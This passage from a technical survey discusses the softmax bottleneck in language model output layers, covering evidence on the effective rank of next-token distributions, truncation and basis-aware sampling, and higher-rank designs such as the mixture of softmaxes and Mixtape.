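The network also has to be able to compute a good hidden state. Computing the shortest one involves inverting a different m × m matrix in each context, but simpler schemes exist. In one, each token's vector has ones in a random set of 24 of the 7,168 coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The hidden state has a positive number α wherever at least one favoured token has a 1, and zeros elsewhere. Every favoured token then has a logit of 24α, and any other token has at most 23α unless the favoured tokens have ones in all 24 of its coordinates. With up to 149 favoured tokens, the chance that this happens to any other token in the vocabulary of 163,840 is below 1%. Computer scientists use the same idea, called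 a Bloom filter, to store sets compactly.

### Whether text requires the difficult sets

Chang and McCallum argue that the bottleneck distorts the probabilities of top words in practice, but Basri and Jacobs say that their results raise questions about whether it "significantly limits the capabilities of LLMs".

Their mathematical results are consistent. A matrix can handle nearly all small sets easily and still fail on a few, and four words at the corners of a parallelogram are far from a random choice. The disagreement is about how often text requires one of the difficult sets. A bound for random sets may be too optimistic for real text, because the plausible next words in a context are usually related to one another, and so are the words that interfere with them. But one hand-picked sentence does not show that contexts requiring difficult sets are common.

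Izzo's numerical fit suggests that the sets a narrow layer cannot produce rarely matter at a width of 2,560. The fit is more relevant than a test on random sets because it used distributions from real text. But Izzo chose the output matrix W to fit those distributions, and a trained model's W may fit them less well.

Grivas and colleagues describe limits but found no language model affected by them. Basri and Jacobs also describe limits, but mainly argue that the most likely tokens escape them. Some later papers cite this literature as if its findings all agreed. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), for example, lists both papers among those showing that the bottleneck partly limits what models can express in practice.

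### Unlikely tokens and sampling

Even if a layer gets the likely tokens right, errors on unlikely ones can matter when a model generates text. Suppose a model gives 1% of its probability to tokens that make no sense in the context, and is otherwise perfect. This adds only 0.01 nats to the cross-entropy. But if the model draws each token at random from its own distribution, a 100-token passage has a 63% chance of containing at least one such token.

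Developers usually avoid this by truncation, which removes unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen level. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues explain why truncation works and propose a method that uses W to choose more precisely which tokens to keep.

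Their first theorem assumes that the model never underestimates a log-probability by more than δ, so that qⱼ ≥ pⱼe^(−δ) for every token j. The probabilities other than token i's then add up to at least (1 − pᵢ)e^(−δ), which leaves

qᵢ ≤ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)e^(−δ) ≤ pᵢ + 1 − e^(−δ).

The model therefore overestimates a token's probability by at most 1 − e^(−δ), so any token it assigns a probability above that threshold must have a true probability greater than zero.

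This assumption is very demanding at practical thresholds. A threshold of 0.01 is safe only if the model underestimates no token's probability by more than 1%. Truncation evidently works well even when the assumption is false, so the theorem explains at best part of its success.

The second theorem uses the output matrix. When the hidden state minimises cross-entropy, q and p have the same average token vector. So if every distribution with that average gives token i a positive probability, token i's true probability is positive too.

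Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues combine the two theorems in a method called basis-aware threshold (BAT) sampling. For a token i that the model has drawn, a linear program looks for a distribution p such that

- pᵢ = 0,
- pⱼ ≤ qⱼe^δ for every token j, and
- p has the same average token vector as q.

If such a distribution exists, the token's true probability might be zero, so the method rejects the token and draws again. Otherwise it accepts the token.

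In their example, d = 1 and the three tokens have weights 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29. The model gives them probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17, and e^δ is 1.9.

| Token removed | Probabilities needed to keep the same average | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.70, 0.30 | Yes, so BAT rejects token 1 |
| 2 | None | No, so BAT accepts token 2 |
| 3 | 0.78, 0.22, 0 | No, since 0.78 is more than 1.9 × 0.33, so BAT accepts token 3 |

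BAT rejects a token with a probability of 0.33 and accepts one with a probability of 0.17, which no probability threshold can do. This happens because, as in stolen probability, token 1's weight lies between those of tokens 2 and 3, so the model cannot make both of them likely without also making token 1 likely.

Solving each linear program with the full W took over a minute, so Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues typically kept only the 20 most important directions in W's singular value decomposition, which reduced the time to about a second. Because the program is unnecessary for tokens above the threshold, the average was typically about 0.1 seconds per token.

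They tested the method by having four sizes of GPT-2 continue 5,000 passages of web text. They compared it with eta sampling, a form of truncation whose threshold depends on the entropy of the distribution, and set both methods to reject the same share of tokens in human text. The MAUVE scores below measure how similar the generated text is to human text, out of 100. They are for restrictive settings, which are close to always choosing the most likely token.

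| GPT-2 size | Eta sampling | Eta sampling with BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Medium | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| Large | 86.0 | 88.4 |
| XL | 87.1 | 89.6 |

At the settings that gave eta sampling its best score, no method was best for every model size. Human judges narrowly preferred BAT, by 43% to 38% in one comparison and 48% to 47% in another, with ties making up the rest. A version based on nucleus sampling did significantly worse than the others.

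On GPT-2 XL, MAUVE rose as the linear program used more directions of W, with the share of rejected human text held fixed. This is the best evidence that the output layer causes some of these errors. But BAT's guarantee holds only if the hidden state is optimal for its context, and a trained network's usually isn't. Even then, it guarantees only that a token's true probability is not exactly zero. If every true probability is positive, as Yang and colleagues assume, this is true of all tokens, and BAT is only a heuristic for finding suspicious ones.

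These results are consistent with those of Basri and Jacobs, since a layer can be accurate on the most likely tokens while its errors fall on the unlikely ones. Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that higher-rank models may have seemed unnecessary because truncation already removes most of the bottleneck's errors. This could explain why narrow models generate good text, but not why they achieve low perplexity, because perplexity is measured without truncation.

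## Whether real next-token distributions have effectively high rank

An output layer of width d is certain to have a large squared error only if the squared singular values of the log-probability matrix A, after the d largest, have a large sum. Three groups of researchers have measured something close to this. Their results range from a few hundred dimensions to more than 10,000, mostly because they used different matrices and measures of error.

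### The high-rank hypothesis

Yang and colleagues hypothesise that A has high rank for natural language, possibly as high as the size of the vocabulary.

Their first informal argument is that next-token probabilities, such as that of "korea" after "north", depend on subtle differences in context. This implies that the rows of A differ, but a matrix with many different rows can still have low rank. Suppose that a text has twenty yes-or-no properties, such as whether it is formal, and that each property adds a fixed list of numbers to the logits. These properties distinguish 2²⁰ (about a million) kinds of context, but the rank is at most 21 because every row of logits is a baseline plus some of the same twenty lists.

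High rank requires interactions, where the effect of one property depends on another. For example, how strongly the last word "north" predicts "Korea" depends on the topic. If every pair of the twenty properties had its own effect, the rank could be as high as 211. If every combination of properties had its own effect, only the vocabulary size would limit the rank. The rank therefore depends on how many interactions matter, which we can't determine from one example.

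Their second argument is that linguists don't know of any set of a few hundred basic meanings that generates all the others. But the dimensions of an output layer don't have to be meanings. We can replace the columns of W with any invertible mixture of them, adjust the hidden states to match, and get exactly the same predictions. So a few hundred dimensions could be enough, even if none of them corresponds to anything a linguist would recognise.

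Yang and colleagues also mention that increasing d beyond several hundred did not help in earlier research or in their own preliminary experiments. This seems to count against them, since a wider layer should have helped if low rank were the main problem. They attribute the result to overfitting caused by the extra parameters, which is plausible for the small datasets that researchers used then.

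### Why exact rank settles nothing

If a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix has rank 10 and its ten nonzero singular values are all 1,000, adding an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each entry raises the rank to 10,000 with probability 1. But the largest singular value of the error matrix is only about 2, so by Weyl's inequality no singular value changes by more than about 2. Ten dimensions still account for 99.9% of the squared norm.

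Log-probabilities estimated from text have much larger errors than this. If a context occurs n times and a token follows it with probability p, the estimated log-probability has a standard error of about 1/√(np). For a token with a probability of 1% in a context that occurs 1,000 times, the standard error is about 0.3. A matrix of the same size made up of errors that large would have singular values of up to about 60, which would hide any smaller singular values of the true matrix.

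An estimate of A would therefore have full rank even if the true A had rank 10. The true A could also have full rank only because of tiny irregularities. A useful measure has to give less weight to small singular values, and there are several ways to do so.

### Four measures of effective rank

The **stable rank** of a matrix is its squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of its largest singular value, and it never exceeds the rank. Rudelson and Vershynin call it the numerical rank in *Sampling from large matrices* and describe it as a "stable relaxation" of the rank.

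Roy and Vetterli introduced the **entropy-based effective rank** in *The Effective Rank*. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, treat the results as probabilities, and take the exponential of their entropy, which is the perplexity of that distribution. The effective rank lies between 1 and the rank, and equals the rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. In one of their examples, a 4 × 4 correlation matrix with a correlation parameter of 0.9 has rank 4 but an effective rank of about 1.5.

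The other two measures are the number of dimensions needed for a given Frobenius error and the number needed for a given KL divergence. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem gives the first directly from the singular values, but there is no such formula for the second.

The noisy matrix above has a stable rank of 10, and its best rank-10 approximation has a Frobenius error of 3% of the matrix's norm. But its entropy-based effective rank is about 430. This measure uses singular values without squaring them, so thousands of small ones can add up to almost as much as ten large ones.

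A small artificial language shows how the KL divergence can lead to a different conclusion from the other measures. It has 16 contexts and eight tokens, four common ones with a baseline logit of 5 and four rare ones with a baseline logit of −5. Four features, two for each group, adjust these logits. Each feature raises the logits of two tokens in its group by a fixed amount and lowers those of the other two by the same amount, or does the reverse, depending on the context. The two features in a group split its tokens into different pairs, and the 16 contexts cover every combination of the four features' directions. The rare tokens have a total probability of only 0.1%.

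Each part of this construction is one piece of the singular value decomposition:

| Piece | Size of adjustment | Singular value |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 56.6 |
| Rare tokens, feature 1 | 3 | 24 |
| Rare tokens, feature 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Common tokens, feature 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Common tokens, feature 2 | 0.5 | 4 |

The measures give these results for the same table:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
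| Exact rank | 5 |
| Stable rank | 1.3 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 3.6 |
| Dimensions needed for a Frobenius error below 50% of the norm | 1 |
| Dimensions needed for a Frobenius error below 10% of the norm | 4 |
| Dimensions sufficient for a KL divergence below 0.01 nats | 3 |

Truncation keeps the three dimensions with the largest singular values, so it keeps the features of the rare tokens first, because they are larger. A layer trained for cross-entropy would instead keep the three dimensions that give a low KL divergence, which are the baseline and the features of the common tokens.

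| Rank | Frobenius error of truncation (share of norm) | KL divergence of truncation (nats) | KL divergence if common tokens come first (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 14% | 0.44 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.11 | 0.0006 |

Raising the truncation's rank from 1 to 3 reduces its Frobenius error by more than two-thirds but hardly changes its KL divergence. The singular values alone don't indicate this, because they contain no information about which tokens each rank-one component affects.

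The stable rank is low here because the baseline dominates. The same is probably true of real text, where many tokens are rare in almost every context. A stable rank near 1 would then reflect overall token frequencies and give little information about how predictions depend on context.

### Tables of five-token sequences

Godey and colleagues counted which token followed each sequence of four tokens in text from IMDb film reviews, WikiText and the Pile. They used these counts to build tables in which each row is the next-token probability distribution for one four-token context, and then measured the tables' singular values. They did this with the tokenizers of Llama 2 and Pythia, which have vocabularies of roughly 30,000 and 50,000 tokens.

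They then used the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem to calculate the smallest possible Frobenius error at each rank, as a share of the table's norm. The error falls to half the norm at a rank of 1,000 to 2,000. It becomes negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000, which is more than the width of any model described earlier. They conclude that the distributions have a high rank compared with usual hidden dimensions.

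One problem with using this result against softmax layers is that the table contains probabilities instead of log-probabilities, and even a softmax layer with d = 1 can produce a probability table of full rank.

The other is that many four-token sequences occur only once in a corpus. Such a context has a one-hot row, with a 1 for the token that followed it and zeros elsewhere. If every row were one-hot, the singular values would depend only on how often each token appears. Let P be the table and nⱼ the number of contexts followed by token j. Then PᵀP is a diagonal matrix with entries nⱼ, so the singular values are the square roots √nⱼ, and

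relative error at rank d = √(share of contexts not followed by one of the d most common tokens).

The error would fall to half once the d most common tokens followed 75% of the contexts. Randomly shuffling the next tokens among the contexts would destroy any relationship between the two but leave the error at every d unchanged.

If token frequencies followed Zipf's law, the error would fall to half at about 2,100 dimensions for Llama 2's vocabulary and 2,900 for Pythia's, not far from the 1,000 to 2,000 that Godey and colleagues found. The match is worse with more dimensions, because Zipf's law would still leave an error of 26% to 33% at 15,000 dimensions. Real tables have rows that are not one-hot, and real token counts need not follow Zipf's law exactly. But much of the measured curve could come from token frequencies alone.

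Taking logarithms would not solve this problem. If we replace the zeros with a small positive number so that their logarithms are finite, the singular values of the row-centred table are approximately proportional to √nⱼ, which gives nearly the same curve. Yet a layer with d = 2 can predict one-hot rows almost perfectly.

Godey and colleagues' experiments with trained output layers also give a much lower figure than their tables do, since performance fell noticeably only at ranks below about 1,000.

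### Fitting 84,000 contexts by cross-entropy

Izzo's fit of a rank-2,560 logit matrix avoids both problems because it uses a softmax and minimises cross-entropy. The fit matched the distributions counted in the Pile better than any trained Pythia model did, and Izzo concludes that the high-rank hypothesis does not hold for these contexts.

A random sample of training contexts would consist almost entirely of strings that occur once, so Izzo grouped strings by length and number of occurrences and drew equally from each group where possible. This gave 83,963 strings of 1 to 64 tokens, of which 31,999 occur fewer than 1,000 times in the Pile and 8,444 occur at least a million times.

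One possible explanation for the good fit is that most of the rows are nearly one-hot. But although half of the contexts have an entropy of 0.24 nats or less, the mean is 1.59, so the other half must average at least

2 × 1.59 − 0.24 = 2.94 nats,

which is about the uncertainty of choosing among 19 equally likely tokens. There are about 42,000 contexts in this half, 16 times the number of dimensions. Near-one-hot rows therefore explain at most half of the sample. Izzo reports the fit for the sample as a whole, so it may be somewhat worse for the uncertain contexts.

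A more complete explanation is that a counted distribution gives zero probability to every token that never followed the context. With the moment-curve construction, a single output matrix with d = 2,560 can come as close as we like to any number of such distributions, provided that each has at most 1,280 distinct next tokens. Every context that occurs 1,280 times or fewer meets this condition. The moment curve isn't practical, but even a random output matrix of this width could rank about 110 typical tokens above the rest of Pythia's vocabulary.

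So the fit is good evidence that a layer of width 2,560 can reproduce which tokens followed each context and in what proportions. It provides little evidence about the relative probabilities of tokens that never followed a given context, and those tokens can account for most of the squared error in log-probability.

Izzo's main caveat is that the fit covers far fewer contexts than a model sees in training. Rank depends on the number of different contexts, not on how often they occur. This weakens Izzo's suggestion that the comparison may be fairer than it looks because the sampled strings occur about 254 billion times in total, close to the number of predictions a Pythia model makes in training. About 95% of those occurrences must come from the 8,444 most frequent strings, 77% of which are only one or two tokens long.

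A larger sample might not be harder to fit, though. Izzo estimates that at most about 1% of randomly chosen training contexts would have more than one recorded continuation. Nearly all the rows in a full table would therefore be one-hot, and one-hot rows are easy to predict at low rank. It is still unknown whether the fit would work for a much larger number of frequent contexts with uncertain continuations.

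The counted distributions can also be far from the true ones. The string "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once in the sample's source text, so its counted distribution has an entropy of zero. The largest Pythia model's prediction has an entropy of 6.15 nats, equivalent to about 470 equally likely tokens. This prediction is surely closer to the true distribution, since many other words could follow. For rare contexts, the fit beats the trained models partly by reproducing sampling noise.

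Counts are more reliable for the 36,046 contexts that occur at least 10,000 times. Among these, the largest Pythia model's errors are strongly correlated with the entropy of the counted distribution (a rank correlation of 0.81). A bottleneck in the output layer could explain part of this, because distributions with many likely tokens are harder for a narrow layer. Izzo also finds that among frequent contexts with high entropy, errors are smaller for longer strings (a correlation of −0.70). The same output layer serves strings of every length, so this suggests that at least part of the problem is in how the network computes the hidden state.

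### Low rank in the outputs of trained models

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty study a larger table. Each row is a history, the beginning of a text. Each column pairs a future, a possible continuation, with a token that might come after it. The entry is the model's row-centred logit for that token, given the history followed by the future.

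They took about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia, and kept the 50 tokens most likely to follow each future. This gives a matrix with about 10,000 rows and 500,000 columns. For each of five trained models, the singular values approximately follow a power law,

σᵢ ≈ C × i^(−α).

The exponent α is 0.536 for OLMo-7b, an open model with seven billion parameters, and between 0.561 and 0.573 for the other four models, including Mamba-1.4b, which is not a transformer. For an untrained OLMo-1b, α is only 0.374.

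Golowich, Liu and Shetty emphasise that α = ½ is a threshold. The squared singular values are proportional to i^(−2α), so their sum stays finite as the matrix grows only if α is above ½. In that case, a fixed rank is enough for any given relative error, however many histories and futures we add. If α is below ½, a sufficiently small relative error requires a rank proportional to the size of the matrix.

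But a fixed rank can still be enormous. The share of the squared norm that a power law leaves beyond rank 500, in a matrix with n rows, is

(501^(−2α) + … + n^(−2α)) / (1 + 2^(−2α) + … + n^(−2α)).

| Model | α | Share beyond rank 500, n = 10,000 | Share beyond rank 500 as n grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1b | 0.573 | 17% | 37% |
| OLMo-7b | 0.536 | 24% | 61% |
| OLMo-1b, untrained | 0.374 | 58% | 100% |

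These figures leave out the largest singular value, as the fit for α did, so the share of the full squared norm is lower. A matrix of the same shape filled with independent random numbers would leave about 94% beyond rank 500, so the trained models' matrices have much more low-rank structure than chance would give. But for OLMo-7b, 24% of the squared norm corresponds to a Frobenius error of 49%, so few people would call the approximation close.

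In the limit, halving the Frobenius error would take about 7,600 dimensions with Llama-1b's exponent and 130 million with OLMo-7b's. This calculation extends the power law far beyond the data, and a small change in α changes the result enormously. Golowich, Liu and Shetty note that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as the matrix grows, so it is hard to be confident that a value as low as 0.536 would stay above the threshold of ½.

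Low-rank approximation looks better when measured by KL divergence. For OLMo-7b, as the rank rises from 5 to 500, the average KL divergence of the truncated matrix falls from several tenths of a nat to roughly a tenth. An increase of 0.1 nats in cross-entropy raises perplexity by about 11%. The best rank-500 matrix for KL divergence would do at least as well, since truncation minimises squared error instead. These divergences cover only the 50 tokens kept for each future, so they leave out most of the vocabulary.

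A later paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), uses another measure. It counts a model as approximately low-rank if its logits are close to those of a low-rank model on average over the entries. A model could meet this condition even if its logits were far from the low-rank model's in a small share of contexts.

### What models can reveal about language

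All of these singular values describe models rather than language itself. The output layer limits the rank of any model's ordinary next-token table to d. If English needed 50,000 dimensions, a model with d = 4,096 would still produce a table of rank 4,096 or less, so its logits can't show that 4,096 dimensions are enough.

The output layer doesn't limit the rank of the table of histories and futures in this way. Golowich, Liu and Shetty show that even with d = 1, the table's rank could grow exponentially with the length of the text. Its approximately low rank is therefore a real discovery about trained models, but it doesn't show whether their output layers are wide enough. In a low-rank version of this table, a single short vector for each history has to work for every future. An output layer receives a new hidden state after every token, so it could be wide enough even if the table had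 a very high rank.

There is some evidence that the structure comes from the text. When Golowich, Liu and Shetty compared low-rank approximations from different models, the spaces spanned by their columns overlapped substantially for the trained models but not for the untrained one. So if one history's logits are close to a weighted sum of other histories' logits in one trained model, much the same relationship tends to hold in another. Still, all the trained models learned from human text through narrow output layers, so they could all fail to capture the same features of it.

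These relationships are accurate enough to generate text. Golowich, Liu and Shetty approximated the logits for a new history as a weighted sum of the logits for 40,000 other histories, and used the same weights to generate 15 tokens. The KL divergence from OLMo-1b's real predictions totaled 2.85 nats, or 0.19 per token. When OLMo-1b was given only the previous five tokens, the total was 17.77 nats. Because the sum could include 40,000 histories, the experiment shows that histories are linearly related, but not that a few hundred dimensions are enough.

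The changes during training are harder to interpret. In OLMo-1b, the KL divergence between the model and its low-rank approximation falls sharply early in training, then slowly rises. This may be because the model first learns broad patterns that take few dimensions, then finer distinctions that take more. If so, a low-rank matrix would approximate a better model's logits less well, and the effective rank measured in current models would be lower than that of language itself.

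### What each side can still claim

The original hypothesis concerns the full table of true log-probabilities, which can't be estimated well enough by counting tokens in text. To estimate a token's probability to within about 10%, we need to see that token about 100 times in the same context. For a token with a probability of one in a million, the context must occur about 100 million times. Few contexts longer than a word or two are that common, and most tokens in most contexts have probabilities below one in a million. Using a language model's probabilities instead would impose the same rank limit that the test is supposed to examine.

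Supporters of the hypothesis can still say that the exact rank of A is almost certainly greater than d, and that a few thousand dimensions may leave a large squared error, since even the logits of trained models have slowly falling singular values. But neither claim implies a high loss. Godey and colleagues' tables don't show that the loss would be high either, because token frequencies and one-hot rows could produce much of the same result.

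Critics can cite Izzo's fit as the most direct evidence on cross-entropy. The fit makes it unlikely that the output layer alone adds much loss on common contexts when d is 2,560 or more. It doesn't show that language has low rank in general, because it doesn't test the probabilities of unseen tokens or the true distributions behind contexts that occur only once.

Izzo's result also doesn't extend to much narrower layers. Gemma 3 270M, for example, has a hidden dimension of only 640, a quarter of the width used in the fit, and a vocabulary about five times the size of Pythia's. As a claim about cross-entropy, the high-rank hypothesis is therefore much more plausible for small models than for large ones.

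## Output layers built to reach higher rank

Researchers can test whether the rank limit harms language models by removing it and seeing whether the models improve. Several groups have built output layers whose log-probabilities can have a rank far above d without a wider output matrix. Some of these layers improved predictions, but later experiments suggest that higher rank was not the main reason.

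### The mixture of softmaxes

The best-known design is the mixture of softmaxes, which Yang and colleagues proposed in the same paper as the softmax bottleneck theorem. For each context, the network computes K hidden states h₁, …, h_K and K positive weights π₁, …, π_K that add up to 1. The layer multiplies every hidden state by the same output matrix W, applies softmax to each result separately, and averages the K distributions:

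q = π₁ softmax(Wh₁) + … + π_K softmax(Wh_K).

For comparison, they also built a mixture of contexts, which averages the hidden states and then applies a single softmax. The average π₁h₁ + … + π_K h_K is also a vector of length d, so the logits still have rank at most d. When the layer averages probabilities instead, each log-probability is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is not a linear function of the hidden states.

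Suppose that d = 1, the three tokens have weights −1, 0 and 1, and the network gives the hidden states ln 4 and −ln 4 a weight of ½ each.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with hidden state ln 4 | 0.048 | 0.190 | 0.762 |
| Softmax with hidden state −ln 4 | 0.762 | 0.190 | 0.048 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 0.405 | 0.190 | 0.405 |
| Mixture of contexts | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

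No single softmax with this W can produce the mixture's distribution, because token 2's logit is always the average of the other two. Token 2 can therefore never be less likely than both of them, as it is in the mixture. The row-centred log-probabilities are (−1.386, 0, 1.386) for the first row and (0.251, −0.503, 0.251) for the mixture. Neither is a multiple of the other, so a table containing both has rank 2, the highest possible with three tokens after centring.

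Two components and d = 1 are enough for the highest possible rank with a vocabulary of any size, as long as no two tokens have the same weight. Fix the hidden states at 0 and 1 and let only the mixture weights change between contexts. Apart from a constant for each context, the log-probability of a token with weight w is then ln(1 + cx), where x = exp(w) and c depends on the mixture weights. For small c,

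ln(1 + cx) = cx − c²x²/2 + c³x³/3 − …

Each power of x gives a different pattern across the tokens. If all V tokens have different values of x, the first V patterns are linearly independent, so V contexts with suitable values of c give a table of rank V.

However, such a layer still can't match every table. In this example, each context sets only the number c, so all the possible distributions lie on one curve. In general, a mixture has K(d + 1) − 1 adjustable numbers per context. In Yang and colleagues' main experiment, K was 15 and d was 280, which gives 4,214 adjustable numbers, fewer than the 9,999 needed to specify any distribution over their 10,000 tokens. The network also computed all 4,214 from a single vector of 620 numbers. A high enough rank guarantees an exact match for an ordinary softmax layer if the network can produce any hidden states, but not for a nonlinear layer.

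### The experiments of 2017

Yang and colleagues tested the mixture on LSTMs, the recurrent networks that most language models used before transformers. On Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words, they stacked each model's log-probabilities for the test text into a matrix and estimated its rank.

| Output layer | d | Rank | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 400 | 400 | 58.95 |
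| Mixture of contexts | 280 | 280 | 57.55 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 280 | 9,981 | 55.97 |

They then varied the number of components:

| Components | Rank | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,467 | 58.62 |
| 5 | 8,930 | 57.36 |
| 10 | 9,973 | 56.33 |
| 15 | 9,981 | 55.97 |
| 20 | 9,981 | 56.17 |

Perplexity improved until the rank was almost full, then got slightly worse. Yang and colleagues attribute the worsening to overfitting and take the overall pattern as strong support for their theory. But extra components also add parameters, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from higher rank.

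The gain was larger on One Billion Word, a dataset about a thousand times the size of Penn Treebank, with a vocabulary of 100,000. A mixture of seven softmaxes lowered test perplexity from 42.77 to 37.10, a drop of 0.14 nats in loss, with slightly fewer parameters than the softmax model. Perplexity on the training text fell by about as much, from 41.47 to 36.39, so the mixture fitted the data better rather than just overfitting less.

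Yang and colleagues also ran a control in which rank could not matter because the vocabulary was far smaller than d. They trained models to predict single characters, using only the letters and the space. The softmax and the best mixtures both scored 1.49 bits per character. This is evidence against the idea that mixtures help language models regardless of vocabulary size. The rank explanation predicts this result, but so does any other explanation that depends on a large vocabulary.

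The mixture was slower to train than softmax because it computes and stores K distributions over the whole vocabulary. With equal batch sizes, training on Penn Treebank took 1.9 times as long as with softmax, and training on One Billion Word took 3.8 times as long. When each model used its best settings on a single GPU, training on One Billion Word took 5.7 times as long.

### Bending the logits

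One way to raise the rank with less computation is to apply a nonlinear function to each logit and then use an ordinary softmax. Kanai and colleagues proposed sigsoftmax, which adds no parameters. It multiplies exp(z) by the sigmoid function 1/(1 + exp(−z)) before dividing by the total. This is equivalent to replacing each logit z with 2z − ln(1 + exp(z)), a curve whose slope falls from 2 for very negative logits to 1 for large positive ones.

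In their example, d = 1 and the tokens have weights 1, 2 and 0. Under softmax, the second token's lead over the third in log-probability is always twice the first token's. Under sigsoftmax, it is 1.86 times as large when the hidden state is 1 and 2.12 times as large when it is −1. The row-centred table therefore has rank 2 instead of 1, although the predictions change only slightly.

On Penn Treebank, sigsoftmax raised the rank from 402 to 4,640 and lowered perplexity from 50.5 to 49.2. These perplexities are lower than those above partly because the models kept adapting to the test text during evaluation.

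Ganea and colleagues let the model learn the function during training, as an increasing function made of about 100,000 straight pieces. This lowered perplexity from 58.37 to 57.25 on Penn Treebank and from 65.22 to 64.86 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles. An epoch, one pass through the training text, took about 70 seconds on Penn Treebank, compared with 60 for softmax and 150 for a mixture of 15 softmaxes, which had a lower perplexity of 56.43. Ganea and colleagues describe the mixture as "several orders of magnitude" more computationally demanding than softmax, but by their own timings it took 2.5 times as long on Penn Treebank and about 4.6 times as long on WikiText-2.

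They also quote a bound on how far a simple function can raise the rank. If d = 2, squaring a logit gives

(h₁w₁ + h₂w₂)² = h₁²w₁² + 2h₁h₂w₁w₂ + h₂²w₂²,

which has three terms, each a number for the context times a number for the token. The squared logits therefore have rank at most 3. In general, raising every entry of a rank-d matrix to the power p gives a rank of at most

(d + p − 1)! / (p! (d − 1)!).

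If the function is squaring, it limits the rank to d(d + 1)/2. At d = 572, this limit exceeds 163,840, Kimi K3's vocabulary size, so the layer could reach full rank. But Ganea and colleagues point out that a full-rank matrix need not be close to the true one, so they learn the function instead of choosing it in advance.

Unlike a mixture, an increasing function can't make any new set of tokens outrank the rest for a given W, because it never changes the order of the logits. If the vectors for "king", "woman", "queen" and "man" form a parallelogram with "king" opposite "woman", then "king" and "woman" still can't both outrank the other two, however high the rank. A mixture can rank them both higher by making "king" likely in one component and "woman" in another, as it did with tokens 1 and 3 above.

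### Mixtape

In 2019, Yang, Luong and colleagues, in *Mixtape*, found a way to get most of the mixture's benefit with only one softmax. Like the mixture of contexts, their layer averages K sets of logits, but the weights in the average differ between tokens as well as between contexts. The logit of token i is

π₁ᵢ(h₁·wᵢ) + … + π_Kᵢ(h_K·wᵢ).

Because the weights depend on i, the sum no longer reduces to one hidden state times W, so the rank can exceed d. K is 4 throughout.

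To save time, they gave separate weights only to the most common tokens, the top 10% in their language models. All other tokens share one set of weights, so the part of the table for those tokens still has rank at most d. The times below are for One Billion Word with the same amount of GPU memory.

| Output layer | Perplexity, Penn Treebank | Perplexity, One Billion Word | Training time relative to softmax |
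|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 59.19 | 42.77 | 1 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 56.14 | 37.10 | 8.5 |
| Mixtape | 56.37 | 36.52 | 1.6 |
| Mixtape without shared weights | 56.33 | 36.77 | 6.9 |

Sharing weights made almost no difference to perplexity, even though it kept 90% of the vocabulary at low rank. This fits the argument that errors on rare tokens add little to cross-entropy, so any effect of rank here would come from the common tokens.

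### Whether the rank caused the gains

Yang and colleagues' own experiments give some reason for doubt. On Penn Treebank, the mixture of contexts achieved 47% of the mixture of softmaxes' improvement over softmax, with a rank of only 280. On Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations, it achieved 71%. On WikiText-2, however, it was slightly worse than softmax, while the mixture of softmaxes was about two points better.

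Parthiban, Mao and Inkpen (2021), in *On the Softmax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models*, tested whether rank explains performance. They generalised sigsoftmax to a family of functions with two adjustable numbers, one for where the curve bends and one for its slope below the bend. Changing these numbers changes the rank without adding parameters. They trained models over a grid of settings and found that the correlation between rank and test performance was 0.48 on Penn Treebank and 0.53 on WikiText-2.

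When they kept only the models within a one-point range of perplexity, the correlations fell to 0.24 and 0.21, and they concluded that the relationship is fairly weak. The drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because restricting the range of one variable usually lowers a correlation even when the relationship is real.

Their comparison of different layers is stronger evidence. They trained each model from 11 random starting points and averaged the results.

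| Output layer | Rank, Penn Treebank | Perplexity, Penn Treebank | Rank, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 402 | 57.08 | 402 | 64.63 |
| Sigsoftmax | 5,113 | 57.05 | 6,634 | 64.35 |
| Generalised sigsoftmax | 8,904 | 57.00 | 10,122 | 64.50 |
| Learned increasing function | 496 | 56.80 | 524 | 64.16 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 9,981 | 54.91 | 15,734 | 61.96 |

On Penn Treebank, raising the rank from 402 to 8,904 improved perplexity by only 0.08, which is not statistically significant. The learned function did better with a rank of about 500. Learning a good shape did not explain its advantage either. When Parthiban and colleagues froze the function at its random starting values, perplexity on Penn Treebank rose only from 56.81 to 56.82. The learned function also gave a higher perplexity on the training text than softmax, so they suggest that it works as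 regularisation, which reduces overfitting.

They then looked for other explanations of the mixture's larger gain. In one experiment, they kept 15 components but reduced dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The rank rose and test perplexity got worse. A higher rank is therefore not enough to improve predictions, though it may still help, since less dropout also causes more overfitting.

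In another experiment, Parthiban and colleagues removed some of the original mixture's advantages over softmax, which included a smaller batch size and a final network state of 620 numbers instead of 400. With equal batch sizes and about 17.5 million parameters each, the mixture had a perplexity of 56.39 and the softmax model 56.45, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.62). They had tuned the regularisation of both models, but acknowledge that other settings might favour either one.

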